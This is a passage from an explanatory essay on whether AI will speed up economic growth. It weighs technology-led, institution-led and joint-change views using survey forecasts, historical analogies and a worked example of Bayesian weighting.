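Thorstad also thinks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom misread this record in a well-known argument for an explosion. Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, more intelligent designers could double it sooner, and the machines they designed sooner still. But the effort had grown enormously, so machines that took over the research would have to keep getting better at it just to hold the pace steady.

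Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence, but his objections don't show that the feedback is too weak. Some growth models already assume that ideas get harder to find and still predict acceleration once machines do the research. His hardware figures also leave out better algorithms, whose effect Cunningham and colleagues have since tried to measure. In the discussion under Harris's summary, one contributor stresses that the paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Growth could jump to 10 per cent a year and stay there, which would greatly change the world economy without any runaway improvement in machines.

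### If institutions set the pace

If institutions are what slows change, capable machines arrive long before the growth they make possible, as electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is the clearest example of this position. A forecaster who agrees with them would watch laws, how firms organise work, and adoption surveys, and would expect growth to lag capable AI by decades.

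A recent panel's forecasts fit this view. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with very accurate forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In the resulting paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Government and private forecasters usually predict between 1.7 and 2.0 per cent.

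In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress, in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories by 2030, and a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress, in which machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. American growth averaged about 4 per cent in the post-war boom.

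We can't tell from these numbers why the economists expect so little. They may think that firms will take decades to adapt, or that some essential work will still need people. They expected job retraining to add only 0.2 percentage points of growth in the rapid scenario, so they probably don't think a lack of retraining is what would hold the economy back.

A low forecast may also have little to do with institutions. Acemoglu, who argued that insecure rulers block inventions, expects AI to add very little to growth, but Fisher and Severini report mainly technological reasons for his forecast. Acemoglu thinks AI learns largely by copying people, so it will bring smaller gains in work where good results are hard to measure.

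Small differences in growth rates become very large over time:

| Forecast | Economy | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as modelled in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | World | 2.19% | 32 years |
| Panel economists, rapid AI progress, 2050 | United States | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Panel AI experts, rapid AI progress, 2050 | United States | 5.3% | 13 years |
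| Growiec and Prettner, after machines can do all work | World | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Aschenbrenner, by the end of this decade | World | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |

Even the median AI expert expects the economy to double every 13 years, which is close to the 15-year doubling time of Hanson's industrial growth mode and so is not a forecast of a new mode.

Comparing countries would help test the view that institutions set the pace. If a country with capable AI, plenty of electricity and few legal obstacles grew much faster than its neighbours, that would suggest rules had been holding the others back. If it grew no faster, the limit would more likely be the technology, or habits that a government can't change quickly.

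### If both have to change together

Suppose a transition needs both a technical advance and a change in law or organisation, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 25 per cent. If each always leads to the other, it is 50 per cent, and if each prevents the other, it is zero. A forecaster who knew both separate chances exactly, but not how the two changes affect each other, could conclude only that the chance of both is between zero and 50 per cent.

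When technological and institutional change encourage each other, they tend to come in clusters with long quiet periods between them. In the American 1920s, for example, cheap power, new factory layouts and better-schooled workers arrived at about the same time. A forecaster extrapolating from the years before would have missed the surge, and would have expected too much afterwards if they then extrapolated from it.

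On this view, a few years of slow growth are also hard to interpret. Growiec and Prettner mention the "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms reorganise around a new technology, and rises later. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making goods to redesigning the business. If the other 95 each produce as much as before, output per worker falls by 5 per cent, even though the firm may be preparing for a large gain. The statistics would look the same at this stage if the redesign were going to achieve nothing. Better signs of future growth are how much firms with capable AI spend on reorganising and training, and whether new firms that start out with AI outgrow the old ones.

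### If institutions are the trigger

Hanson earlier forecast that machines would replace human labour and start a new growth mode. In his essay *Finish The Industrial Revolution, Or Bust*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives organisation a much larger role, writing that the core cause of the Industrial Revolution was better ways to organise and optimise effort. His examples are mathematics in accounting, engineering and science; new kinds of hierarchy and profession; and capitalism. Mathematics is knowledge and so counts as technology, but the other examples are institutions.

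If Hanson is right, the next jump could come from using the same methods in areas where people have so far kept them out. He would let profit-seeking organisations run more of education, medicine, law, government and even fertility. Nobody could predict such a jump from trends in computer hardware. The closest thing to a warning might be a city, country or industry that adopted a new form of organisation and kept growing quickly after catching up with its best rivals. Fast growth before then could just come from copying them.

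Hanson himself expects something closer to decline. He argues that before industry, many separate cultures competed, and harmful habits tended to die out with the groups that held them. Since then, trade and travel have made cultures more alike, wealth has let people survive bad habits, and customs have changed faster. Unless industrial methods spread further, he expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim to replace today's dominant culture, and the world to lose industry for a while. He doubts that AI would prevent this, because an AI culture modelled on human culture would have the same fault.

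The essay gives no dates or measurements, so it is hard to test. Its forecast also requires that small religious groups keep their members and customs as they grow into a majority, which they might not do. But a forecaster who takes the essay seriously would watch birth rates and the variety of cultures instead of test scores.

The burials at Sungir, north-east of Moscow, are a reason for caution about whether organisation alone can start a transition. In about 32,000 BC, hunter-gatherers there buried adults and children in clothes sewn with thousands of beads, as if they belonged to a ruling family. Morris reports that most archaeologists think plentiful local food let a few people take control, but that such chiefs could not become kings without farming. Others think that people could have formed complex societies at any time and usually chose not to. On the majority view, a new form of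 organisation appeared without a lasting change in technology and then disappeared.

### Are these disagreements about history?

Fisher and Severini divide participants in the AI debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and trace the dispute to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology? How far ahead can anyone forecast technology? Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that appear as an economy becomes more complex? They think science can't prove an answer to any of these, so people rely on their views of history and technology.

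In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This supports the claim that the technology's progress is not the main point of dispute. It is only a partial test, because two people can agree about the history of steam and electricity and still disagree about whether AI could run a hospital.

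An older survey comes closer to showing that the history forecasters consider influences their forecasts. Every expert in it thought there was a 90 per cent chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. Davidson points out that the organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, when growth was fairly steady, and not its enormous rise over the previous ten thousand years. The choice of period probably affected the answers, but we can't be sure because nobody gave a second group the longer record.

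Thorstad and Acemoglu are harder to fit into this account because both rely heavily on evidence about research and machines. Fisher and Severini cite some of this evidence themselves, including an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Other researchers can check that estimate, and they can also check how much AI speeds up its own development. Whether a machine is truly intelligent hardly matters to a growth forecast if the machine can do the work.

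Modis thinks that growth naturally follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini report that about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. Modis had called his prediction notional, and one bad fit doesn't refute S-curves in general, but it shows that forecasts based on this view can fail.

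So Fisher and Severini are right that forecasts reaching decades ahead depend heavily on assumptions about history, but they underestimate how much of the dispute measurements can settle. They also make the useful point that forecasts can influence the outcome, because companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, which makes it more likely to arrive.

### A worked example

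A forecaster who isn't sure what sets the pace can give each view a weight and combine their predictions. The numbers in this table are only an illustration, not estimates:

| View | Starting weight | Chance of fast growth within ten years | Chance of three years of strong AI and little growth | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology sets the pace | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Institutions set the pace | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
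| Both have to change together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

At the start, the overall chance of fast growth within ten years is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Then three years pass in which AI becomes very capable but growth hardly changes. The forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the chance of that outcome, which gives 0.08, 0.32 and 0.10, and divides each result by their total, 0.50. If the chances of fast growth under each view stay the same for the next ten years, the overall chance falls to

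0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15.

More than half of that 0.15 still comes from the view that technology sets the pace, even though the forecaster now thinks that view is probably wrong. Someone who had started with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would also have lowered their forecast on the same evidence, from 0.38 to about 0.25, so the two would still disagree.

The result depends heavily on how likely the three slow years would be if technology sets the pace. A supporter of the AI Futures Project might call them quite likely, because the laboratories improve first and the rest of the economy follows. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the forecast falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. The forecaster should therefore write down this chance before the three years begin, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that protects a favourite view.

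The example leaves out the possibility that institutions trigger a transition, which gives it zero weight. Nobody has a good way to estimate how often a new form of organisation starts one, but the rate is almost certainly above zero.

### Did anyone foresee the Industrial Revolution?

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were the economists best placed to foresee the Industrial Revolution, but Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that they were all unaware of it and dismissed the possibility of such a change. An ordinary person in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that a more important one was under way in England.

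Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had good reasons to expect growth to end. Food, wool and the charcoal used to make iron all came from land, and the amount of land was fixed. As population and output grew, farmers would have to use worse fields or work the good ones harder, and the returns to labour and capital would fall until growth stopped. Better techniques and institutions could delay this but not prevent it. Some historians of economics think that Smith and his successors thought the end of growth was very distant, but that would not mean they expected growth to speed up.

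Their theory fitted the history they knew, but it failed once coal made land less of a constraint. Coal was already a major source of energy by 1700, so the evidence was available well before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, but he would have had to recognize that it undermined his argument.

Earlier writers such as Francis Bacon and the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens imagined the machines, but there is no clear sign that either man expected machines to transform how whole societies lived. Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, described a state research institute with flying machines and submarines. In the 1670s Huygens designed an engine driven by gunpowder and thought such engines could be useful in transport and industry.

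This failure of foresight is a reason not to treat the low forecasts of today's economists as decisive. It is much weaker evidence that a singularity is coming, because people remember the revolution Smith missed but forget most of the predicted revolutions that never happened. Von Foerster's prediction of an infinite population is a rare failed one that people still remember.

A forecaster who waited for a sudden change might also have missed the Industrial Revolution while it was happening. Wrigley notes that change in England between 1600 and 1850 was mostly gradual, and that incomes and life expectancy rose faster afterwards. He thinks the main puzzle is why growth did not stop, since every earlier boom had. A forecaster could similarly and usefully ask what would normally end an AI boom, such as a shortage of electricity, chips or people to do the remaining work, and check whether that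 limit is getting weaker.
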